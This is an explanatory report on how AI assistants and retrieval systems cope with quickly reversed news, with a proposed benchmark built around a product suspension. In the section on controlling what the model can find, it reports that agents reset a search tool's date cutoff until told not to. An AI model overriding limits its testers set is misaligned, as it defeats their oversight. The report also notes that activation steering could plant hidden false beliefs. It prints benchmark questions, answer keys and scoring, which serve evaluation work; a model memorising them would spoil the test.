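That comparison is best left to someone other than Claude. Willison uses GPT-5.6 Luna, a competitor's model, to summarise changes in Anthropic's prompts, partly for its low cost but mainly because he is concerned that the instructions in Claude's prompt could affect Claude's opinion of them. A competitor's model could also have biases, but it is not working under the instructions it assesses.

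Outsiders can check even less when a company keeps its prompts private. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes to how its consumer products behave, including changes made through system messages. But if OpenAI gave ChatGPT a notice about the three mathematics preprints it withdrew in October 2026, users would have no official copy to check for omissions.

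## Training methods and system designs that have been tried

A notice in a system prompt covers one event, and general instructions often have little effect. Researchers have also trained models further, altered their computations as they answer, and built databases that record when each fact was true. Hardly any of this work used announcements that were quickly reversed, so applying it to them requires some inference.

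### Fine-tuning on withdrawn facts

Park and colleagues found that models often drop a correct answer when one reason for it is withdrawn, then trained five of their models on the same kinds of task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. Each dataset supplied 250 training cases, and each case came in two versions, one where the answer should stay the same after the withdrawal and one where it should change. The candidate task had twice as many examples. The models learned to answer without giving a written reason.

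The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. "Own" means the models were trained on the dataset they were tested on, and "candidates" means they were trained only on the candidate task.

| Dataset | Should stay, own | Should stay, candidates | Should change, own | Should change, candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | +44.5 | – | +9.2 | – |
| Movements | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |
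| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |

After training, Qwen3-14B kept 99.8% of the answers it should have kept on the candidate task, up from 17.1%. No instruction came close to that. But the same training raised its score on the FOLIO logic puzzles only from 31.6% to 36.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. Gemma-3-4B improved the most on FOLIO, from 7.2% to 30.6%, but its accuracy on answers that should have changed fell from 89.8% to 77.4%, so it may simply have become more inclined to repeat its first answer.

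Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the patterns of each task rather than a general way to reconsider evidence. A developer would therefore need examples of withdrawn government orders to train a model to handle them. The existing examples could even do harm by teaching a model to disregard withdrawn orders, because every withdrawal in them removes a statement from the evidence.

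### Rewards for resolving conflicts between documents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward r with those of the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The further A is from 0, the more that attempt changes the model. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

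*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two kinds of conflict: documents that contradict each other, and documents that contradict what the model learned in training. When training mixes the two, the kind that produces larger values of A can dominate. ReCon therefore compares the average size of A for each kind at every step. If the gap is too wide, it adds questions of the kind with the smaller average, taken from recent questions on which every attempt failed. It then restarts a failed attempt from a point where the model suddenly became uncertain about the next token, and generates new endings from there.

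Ma and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer. On a set of questions with conflicting documents, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6 after ordinary GRPO and 82.8 after ReCon. On a set it had not trained on, the scores were 53.3 and 58.7. Restarting failed attempts from the beginning gave only 77.5 on the original set, so the choice of restart point evidently matters. The training ran on eight A800 processors, which is modest for a company but far more computing power than a notice requires.

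The reward is poorly suited to reversals because it depends only on whether the answer matches the correct one (1 if it does, 0 if not). If the question is whether a lifted order is in force, "no" earns the full reward even if the model concludes that the order never existed. Training would have to include questions about the past to teach the difference.

### Training an agent to search by date

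Courts usually have to apply the law that was in force when the events took place, so the newest version of a law is often the wrong one. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with LegalSearch-R1, an agent for Chinese legal questions. The agent can search the web, open pages, and search a store of 16 major statutes in all their past versions. Each article is stored with the dates it was in force. When the agent queries the store, a language model extracts any date from the query, and the store discards versions that were not in force on that date before ranking the rest.

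The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions, of which 2,104 mentioned a year. They rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, but not specifically for using dates. Even so, the number of searches that included an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250 per training step. In the main test, the agent made 502 such searches, compared with 97 to 227 for similar agents.

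One test asked for the exact text of an article as it stood in a given year. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working from memory, scored 63.3. On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4, so nearly all of the smaller model's lead came from the article-text task, which the store answers directly.

One case was an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. LegalSearch-R1 first learned from a web search that the rules on notarised wills had changed in 2021. It then retrieved the older law from the store. Under that law, a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The other systems applied the current law and reached the opposite conclusion. LegalSearch-R1 would probably have made the same mistake if the developers had deleted the old law when it was replaced.

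An assistant could use dates in the same way to look up Fable 5's status on 20 June 2026. But this is easier with statutes than with news, because legislatures publish the dates when laws take effect and lawyers compile them.

### Training a model to search less

To save time and money, several methods teach a model to search only when it has to. The reward in one of them, IKEA, favours correct answers that needed fewer searches, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). *SAAS* (2026) describes how to identify unnecessary searches by comparing the current model's attempts at a question with and without search. The comparison continues throughout training because the model may learn to answer questions that once required a search.

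Training of this kind could backfire for quick reversals. On almost any day, a model can correctly say without searching that South Korea is not under martial law, so the training would discourage it from searching, even on the one night when the country was under martial law. Another method in the survey, R1-Searcher++, trains the model to memorise what it has retrieved so that it searches less later. A model that had memorised the Fable 5 suspension in June might not check again in July.

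*BAPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made search agents more accurate on complex questions but much worse at recognising what they could not answer. It addresses this by rewarding the model for saying "I don't know", but only when the question is beyond its ability. An assistant asked about an hour-old rumour would benefit from this training, provided that the training questions included some that had no reliable answer yet.

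### Steering a model towards the newer fact

A model can also be altered while it answers. Hossain and colleagues did this to investigate why some models favour an older office-holder even though they have learned the newer one's name. Their intervention, Temporal Attractor Steering or TAS, works in three steps:

1. Run the model on many such questions, with and without a date, and record its internal state at one layer. The state is a long list of numbers.
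2. Subtract the undated state from the dated one and average the differences. The result, Δ, represents the effect of adding a date.
3. When the model gets a new question without a date, add a multiple of Δ to its state.

In symbols, the new state is:

h′ = h + αcΔ

Here h is the original state and α sets the strength of the change. The factor c comes from a detector that estimates whether the model holds two competing facts.

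The researchers first applied TAS only to questions where they already knew of such a conflict. For people and organisations left out of the earlier steps, it switched the answer to the newer name in 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. It also changed 15% to 22% of the answers to other questions, which needed no correction. In a related comparison, random changes of the same size worked less often than TAS, so the direction of the change matters.

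With the detector controlling when TAS was applied, the success rate fell to between 3% and 8%, because the detector was barely better than guessing. Putting a date before the question worked more often than TAS on all four models and doesn't require access to a model's internal state. Hossain and colleagues therefore describe TAS as a tool for studying models rather than a fix. They also warn that the same kind of edit could install a false belief without leaving a trace.

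Even a much better version of TAS would not solve the problem of recent reversals. TAS can only bring out a fact the model learned in training, and it pushes the model towards the newer answer without any information about how the older one stopped being true.

### Comparing documents word by word

Dual-confidence contrastive decoding changes how a model uses the documents it has retrieved. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Li, Khondaker and colleagues first ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. They use the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the document's confidence score.

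While writing the answer, the model also works out the next token from each document separately. A second score, c, is high when a document makes one continuation much likelier than the others. The method adds q and c, picks the documents with the highest and lowest totals, and adjusts the model's scores for the next token:

z = z(all) + ε[z(best) − z(worst)]

The model computes the first term from all the documents together. The second term favours tokens that the best document supports and the worst one does not. Its strength, ε, is the gap between the two documents' totals, capped at 1. The model then repeats the calculation for the next token.

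To test this, the researchers built DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how far a supermarket has cut its food waste. Each question comes with one correct document and several that are outdated, false or irrelevant. An outdated document reads as if it were current, with no label such as "archived", and only its date and the period its figures refer to show its age. The researchers withheld the date field from the models, although a document's text may mention a date.

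| Model | Five documents: ordinary | Five documents: new method | Ten documents: ordinary | Ten documents: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method helped every model, but even in the best result, nearly four out of five answers were wrong. On standard question sets with less conflict, the gains were often below one point. A language model graded the DRQA answers, and Li and colleagues did not check its grades against human ones.

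The new method also takes a lot of computation. With ten documents, the model makes eleven calculations for each token instead of one. A version without the token-level score needs only three, and with five documents it did about as well on DRQA as the full method.

The method seems unlikely to favour a current document over an outdated one. A 20 June report that Fable 5 is suspended and the announcement of its return each contain enough information to answer "Can I use Fable 5?", so both would probably score highly. Showing the model the dates would be a simpler remedy, and the researchers acknowledge that a system could use them.

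### A ledger that retires old facts

A developer can try to separate old facts from new ones before the model sees them. MemStrata, a memory system from Yadav's own company, splits each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout", "is" and "1,800 seconds". If the store already has an active entry with the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata closes the old entry, opens a new one and links the two. Searches then return only active entries.

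A fixed rule distinguishes contradictions from restatements because similarity between texts is a poor guide. In 98 labelled pairs of statements, the average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements. A contradiction can change just one number, which alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 pairs of statements about software, where the two statements in each pair were identical except for one value. A small model using MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the set. With basic retrieval, it answered 20% to 47% correctly, partly because it often declined to answer. When Yadav required an answer, accuracy was 63% to 85% with basic retrieval and 93% to 100% with MemStrata. The model then gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with basic retrieval and at most 3% of the time with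 MemStrata. Both took about two seconds, while methods that had a language model check the results took about 16 to 18.

These tests suited the system. Its extraction step handled about 97% of the templated statements, but only about 44% in a trial with messier text. Ordinary retrieval also could not determine which value came later, whereas a web search usually returns some dates.

With the dates from Anthropic, the ledger for Fable 5 should look like this:

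| Entry | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Available | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Entry 2 |
| 2 | Suspended | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Entry 3 |
| 3 | Available | 1 July 2026 | – | – |

On 2 July, a search would return only entry 3. The store could not then be used to answer questions about the suspension, and the model might deny that it had happened. Deleting entry 2 would make this gap permanent. If the entry is only hidden, a later version of the system could still find it by searching by date, which Yadav proposes but did not test.

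Errors could also enter the ledger as entries are recorded. It orders events by when statements about them arrive, so if an assistant read Greenberg Traurig's guide in August, after news of the return, the ledger would mark Fable 5 as suspended again. It also discards word-for-word repeats, so it might discard the news of the return if that news used exactly the same sentence as the launch.

### A store with a "contested" status

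*NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) adds a way to record disagreement. It uses a language model to break documents into single facts and stores each one with a start date, an end date if there is one, links to its sources and a status of active, deprecated or contested. Dates come from the text where possible; otherwise, the document's date serves as the start date.

Two records conflict when their dates overlap and they give different values for something that can have only one at a time. If at least two sources support the newer value, the system marks the older record as deprecated. If the evidence is less clear, it marks both as contested. The standard search returns only active records that are valid on the date in question. A broader search also returns contested records and labels them as disputed.

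The researchers tested the system on questions about facts that had changed in Wikipedia and compared it with ordinary retrieval of whole passages.

| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | NuggetIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved facts that were valid on the date asked about | 84.0% | 93.1% |
| Answers that mixed facts from different periods | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Relevant facts found in the top 20 results | 49.7% | 34.3% |

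The rate of conflicting answers fell by 55%, but the system found nearly a third fewer relevant facts. Building the store for this test cost $1.32, and using it shortened the typical input to the model from 887 tokens to 320.

Most of the benefit came from the dates. Removing the statuses made no measurable difference, because only 84 of the 69,903 facts in the test were deprecated. The system had more trouble finding when a fact stopped being true than when it became true. It found only two-thirds of the end dates, though the ones it found were usually correct.

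For Fable 5, NuggetIndex should handle the suspension much as MemStrata does, deprecating the launch record once two sources had reported the suspension. When Fable 5 returned, the published algorithm would first check whether the new value, "available", matched any existing record about the same subject, including deprecated ones. It would match the launch record, so the algorithm would add the new source to that record and stop. The launch record would stay deprecated and the suspension record would stay active, so the store would still list Fable 5 as suspended on 2 July. If the language model wrote "restored" instead, the system would open a new record as intended. The paper reports no separate test of facts that change back, and the released code may avoid this problem.

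Requiring two sources would help against an isolated false report, such as the claim that Fable 5 had returned on 19 June. It would help less against the tariff rumour of April 2025, which several outlets repeated. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that copied reports could satisfy the rule. The rule could also delay acceptance of a true reversal if only one source had announced it.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens to a newer claim with only one source. In the text, the claim becomes deprecated and the established fact stays active. In the algorithm, both usually become contested, so a standard search would return neither, and a single false report could hide the correct answer.

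A developer can also leave a person to resolve contradictions between documents. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that detects these contradictions but does not resolve them. That could suit a newsroom or a law firm, but most people asking a chatbot about a suspended product don't want to work out for themselves which document is right.

### Separating a rescinded order from a false report

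If MemStrata had processed the false story from Tech Jacks Solutions on 19 June and a correction on 22 June, it would have recorded a suspension until 19 June, three days of availability and then a new suspension. These entries would look the same as those for a real return followed by a second suspension. Yadav calls the ledger bi-temporal, but the fields listed in the paper don't show whether an entry ended because the situation changed or because somebody found a mistake.

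NuggetIndex has the same gap, because "deprecated" can describe either a suspension that ended or, according to the paper, a claim that too few sources supported. It also treats changes to a Wikipedia article as changes in the world, and the paper acknowledges that this can mistake an editor's correction for a real change.

| Method | What it favours | Could it separate "rescinded" from "never happened"? |
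|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on withdrawals | The answer that the remaining evidence supports | Only with training examples of both |
| ReCon | The answer marked as correct | Only with questions about the past |
| LegalSearch-R1 | The version in force on a given date | Yes for repealed laws, if the store is complete |
| TAS | The newer fact in the model's memory | No |
| Dual-confidence decoding | The document that best seems to answer the question | No |
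| MemStrata | The latest value received | Not with its current fields |
| NuggetIndex | Facts valid on a given date | Not by status, though its source links could help |

A store could make the distinction if it also recorded the period during which it accepted each statement and the reason the statement stopped being current.

| Statement | When it held | When the store accepted it | Reason it is no longer current |
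|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 is suspended | 12 June to 1 July | From 12 June | Anthropic restored access |
| Fable 5 is available again | Never | 19 to 22 June | The site withdrew its report as false |

Searches would also have to return these entries when a user asks about the past. Filling in the last column is the hard part because a program or a person has to interpret the correction. Tech Jacks Solutions made this fairly easy by leaving a dated explanation at the story's original address. If it had quietly deleted the page, there would have been no reason to change the entry in the store.

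## How to test an assistant on reversed events

Nobody seems to have published a benchmark of news events that were announced and then quickly reversed. The closest test, in *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), covers software settings instead of news.

Yadav tested a memory system on 130 software changes in which a new value had replaced an old one. The system received all the old statements, then all the new ones, then the old ones again word for word, as might happen if an agent reopened an old file. Nothing had changed back, so the new values were still correct. The repeats cut the system's accuracy from 98.5% to 10.8%, and ordinary retrieval sorted by recency scored 6.9%. Yadav then added a guard that stops the system from restoring a value once it has been replaced, which raised accuracy to 97.7%.

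The guard would fail on Fable 5. The value "available" was replaced on 12 June, so the system would ignore the real return on 1 July. Yadav acknowledges this problem and proves that no fixed rule can avoid it using only the values and the order in which they arrived. A real return and a reread old page both produce the sequence A, B, A, but the right answer is A in the first case and B in the second. A system needs other information, such as who changed the value and when.

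A test of reversals should therefore include both cases. Yadav tested only rereading, in single runs with small models.

The test should ask about the past as well as the present. When Yadav's system showed the model only current values, it answered 95.4% of questions about the present correctly. Adding the old values lowered this to 84.6%. A developer who tested only the present could therefore improve the score by hiding the old values from the model.

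The design below applies ideas from three other benchmarks to Fable 5. *LexKairos* (2026) has questions about whether a version of a law was in force on a given date. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes partial repeals of earlier laws, and *TimelyRAG* (2026) places outdated versions of a policy beside a nearly identical current one.

### Three questions on four dates

The model answers three questions as of each simulated date, using only the documents for that date:

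- Has Anthropic ever suspended Fable 5?
- Is Fable 5 suspended now?
- How much of the suspension has ended?

Testers should ask each question in a new conversation, because the third question reveals that there was a suspension. The model should answer in its own words, since Suzgun and colleagues found that listing answer options raises scores.

Two articles from 27 June make the third date difficult. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that mentioned no change for Fable 5. About four hours later, *Expect Claude Fable 5 to Be Turned Back on* (Pearl, 2026) passed on a forecast that Fable 5 would return within days. A careless reader could mistake either article for news that Fable 5 was back.

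| Simulated date | Documents added | What the newest page describes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Launch reports by Nolan and Axios | The launch |
| 20 June | Anthropic's statement of 12 June; report by Moon | The suspension |
| 28 June | Withdrawal note by Tech Jacks Solutions; articles by Wingrove and Metz and Pearl | A forecast of the return |
| 4 July | Redeployment statement by Anthropic; report by Bove; Tom's Guide report, in a copy saved on 3 July | The suspension |

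The Tom's Guide copy acts as a late repost. It still places the suspension on "Friday", and the copy's own date, 3 July, was also a Friday, so a model that relies on that date could infer that a new suspension had just begun. Some families should also include a harmless repost, such as *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls* (Park, 2026), a 12 July article that described the return correctly. Otherwise a model could do well by discounting late pages.

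These are the correct answers:

| Simulated date | Ever suspended? | Suspended now? | How much has ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | No | No | There has been no suspension |
| 20 June | Yes, on 12 June | Yes | None of it |
| 28 June | Yes, on 12 June | Yes | Only part: approved US organisations may use Mythos 5 |
| 4 July | Yes, from 12 June to 1 July | No | Fable 5 is back for everyone, but Mythos 5 only for approved organisations |

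An assistant can easily get the last answer wrong even when it uses the best source. In its 1 July update, Anthropic announces that access to both models "is now restored", and says only in the text below that Mythos 5 is limited to certain organisations.

A fifth date, the evening of 30 June, would test whether a model can distinguish the end of the export controls from the return of Fable 5. In their experiments on delayed decisions, Merimi and colleagues warned the model that notices might be "unrelated or not yet effective". A test of ordinary assistants should leave out this warning, because users rarely give one.

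### Controls

The test also needs events that were not reversed, or a model could score well by assuming that everything was. But too many of them would hide the opposite error of assuming that nothing was. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 retracted articles. Depending on the model, they wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. A similar check of 34,070 sound articles produced only 55 false claims of retraction. A model that always answered "not retracted" would be right about 99.5% of all these articles but miss every retraction.

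The Fable 5 family has three controls. The first two use the documents for 28 June and concern Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that stayed available. The first is a neutral question about the model's release, which nobody had reversed. The second is a question about why Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June. That reversal is invented, and the documents contradict it, because Anthropic promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order would not affect its other models.

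The third control adds the false report of Fable 5's return on 19 June to the documents for 20 June. The site has since replaced that story, so testers would need an archived copy or a labelled reconstruction. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar control, which adds a recent contradictory rumour to each of 18 of 60 invented company policies.

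| Control | Did it happen? | What holds now? | What has ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.8 | Yes | Opus 4.8 is available | Nothing |
| Invented withdrawal of Opus 4.8 | No | Opus 4.8 is available | Nothing about Opus 4.8 |
| False report of Fable 5's return | Unconfirmed | Suspended, according to Anthropic's latest statement; a return is unconfirmed | Nothing confirmed |

An assistant asked on 20 June should doubt the false report. By 28 June the site had withdrawn its story, so the correct answer was a plain "no".

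### Scoring

A correct answer earns one point, a needless hedge earns nothing, and a false statement loses a point. The examples below are answers to questions asked on 4 July.

| Result | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July." | 1 |
| Needless hedging | "Sources disagree about whether Fable 5 is available." | 0 |
| Denying a real event | "Anthropic never suspended Fable 5." | −1 |
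| Giving an outdated state | "Fable 5 is still suspended." | −1 |
| Treating a rescission as a false report | "Fable 5 is available, so the reports of a suspension were wrong." | −1 |
| Misstating the scope | "Everyone can use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again." | −1 |
| Reporting an event that never happened | "Fable 5 came back on 19 June." | −1 |

Denying the suspension can look like treating it as a false report. Graders should use the "false report" label only when the model cites the return as proof that the suspension never happened. That error means the model found the news of the return and misread it, while a flat denial may mean it failed to search.

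Scope errors can also concern who acted, as in "The government shut Fable 5 down for everyone."

An answer with several errors should receive every label that applies but lose only one point. If testers also run the questions without documents, they can calculate two measures from Ahmed and colleagues, the poisoning rate and the applicability gap.

### How two simple rules would score

Suppose one model always answers from the newest page about the product, and another answers "I can't confirm that" to every question. The family has 21 questions, 12 in the main set and nine in the controls.

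| Document set | Trusts the newest page | Doubts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 20 June | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 28 June | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 July | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Release of Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Invented withdrawal of Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| False report | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total correct | 16 of 21 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| False statements | 5 | 0 |
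| Needless hedges | 0 | 18 |
| Points | 11 | 3 |

This assumes that the first model reads carefully. On 28 June it would identify Pearl's article as a forecast and Fable 5 as still off. On 4 July it would have information about the suspension but would answer that all of it was still in force.

A score of 76% makes the newest-page rule look better than it is. It gets every question right when the newest page is sound, but only one in six when that page is misleading. If m is the share of document sets with a misleading newest page, the rule's accuracy is:

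accuracy = 1 − (5/6)m

Here m is 2/7. If half the sets had a misleading newest page, accuracy would fall to 58%. The overall score depends heavily on how many such sets the testers include, so they should report results for each type of document set.

The penalty for false statements also matters, because without it flat denial would score higher than admitting ignorance. A third model might insist, whatever the date, that Anthropic never suspended Fable 5. In the main set, it would get all three questions right on 11 June, and on 4 July it would correctly answer that Fable 5 was not suspended. That is four correct answers out of 12, while the model that doubts everything gets none. With the penalty, the third model's score falls to −4, below the doubting model's 0.

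### Controlling what the model can find

A live search would return pages from after the simulated date. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool with an adjustable end date, which agents use to fill in missing words in scientific abstracts. The agents tended to reset the date, so the researchers added an instruction forbidding it.

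It is safer to set the date cutoff where the model can't change it. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting test, places a filter between the model and a fixed collection of 14,141 articles, so the model can see only those dated before the simulated day.

The filter works in whole days, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it can let through news from later the same day. On 12 June, for example, Fable 5 was available at noon but not at midnight. Fable 5's status did not change on any of the four dates in the main set.

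Filtering by publication date also fails when publishers edit their pages. A filter set to 11 June would let through a later copy of Anthropic's launch post, with added notes that describe what happened afterward. Testers need copies of pages saved by each simulated date.

A page's date can also be too late. One copy of Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 18 August, although the article is about a letter of 30 June. *CruxBench* (2026), another forecasting test, has a sensible rule for such cases: it dates an event to the earliest time the evidence plausibly became public, and requires a note of how precisely the sources establish that time.

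### Models that already know how the story ends

Controlling the documents a model is given does not remove what it learned in training. Models also do not reliably follow instructions to pretend that it is 20 June and ignore anything later.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models had to answer as if their knowledge ended earlier. They succeeded on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of questions about the indirect effects of later events. One of these indirect questions was when the Tokyo Olympics took place, with knowledge ending in 2018. The right answer was 2020, the planned year, because nobody in 2018 could have known that the pandemic would delay the games. Two reasoning models succeeded on between 48% and 72% of the indirect questions.

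A follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), also covers postponements and cancellations, and reports two success rates. The looser one counts any response that avoids the answer based on later knowledge. A test of reversals should use the stricter one, which requires the correct answer for the earlier date.

The problem is worst over short periods. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events and told them the current date was a week, a month or a year before each event. It counted only events whose dates the model knew. The table shows how often models gave the true date even when the prompt told them not to use later information.

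| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

These models date from 2024, and the questions were awkward because they described the event as having already happened. Asking the models to check their own answers helped a lot, but Gemini still gave the true date 20% of the time at one week. When a reversal is quick, the announcement and the reversal can both fall within a week.

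Testers should use events that happened after the model's training data ends. Chi and colleagues did this by leaving out questions that opened before a model's stated cutoff. This lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without search from 69.2% to 52.7%, so memory had probably inflated the first figure. Stated cutoffs can be wrong, but *LLMLagBench* has 1,713 questions about news events with known dates that help locate a model's real cutoff. Testers can also ask the model about each event without giving it any documents, and drop the events it can already describe correctly.

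On this basis, testers can use the Fable 5 family on Claude Opus 5 but not on Fable 5.1, since Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to the end of June. They need to test Opus 5 through the API, because Anthropic's notice in its own apps includes the whole timeline.

### Checking the answers

A language model can draft timelines for many events, but people need to check them. Chi and colleagues paid reviewers to examine 492 events that their system had extracted from the news. The reviewers accepted 336 and rejected 113 for factual errors, while 43 remained unresolved. Of the rejected events, 60 had a source that did not support the event, 27 had the wrong date and 26 were fabricated.

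The reviewers' labels also fit mistakes about Fable 5:

| Label | Example from the Fable 5 story |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | Fable 5 returned on 19 June |
| Wrong date | The government lifted the controls on 1 July |
| Source mismatch | An article about Mythos 5's clearance, cited for the return of Fable 5 |
| Prediction, not event | Fable 5's return, dated to Pearl's article of 27 June |

The remaining labels cover irrelevant, duplicate, vague and unverifiable events. None marks an event that happened and was later reversed, so testers would have to add the date each state ended.

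Published benchmarks can contain date errors too. One sample question in *ExAnte* sets the current date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, as if that were still in the future, but it had happened on 13 January.

### Keeping the test current

One family is far too small a sample to compare models, because its 21 questions share one story and a model that misunderstands the story will get several of them wrong. With 100 unrelated families, the margin of error is about six percentage points for a model that answers a given question correctly 90% of the time. Detecting rare errors takes more families, because if a model denies a real event in 2% of families, there is a 13% chance that a test of 100 families would show no denials.

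The families also become less useful as the events enter newer models' training data. Testers should add recent reversals regularly and retire old families separately for each model, since an event may be in one model's training data but not another's. They could also run the newest families with live search. This would test the whole product, but they couldn't repeat the runs exactly because search results change. They would also need to check the expected answers on the day of each run in case there had been another reversal.

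Scores go out of date as well. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends recording the exact model, the test dates, how the model was accessed, the system's settings and the kind of change that should prompt a new test. A brand name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough. For reversals, the record should also include whether search was on and whether the system prompt mentioned the event.
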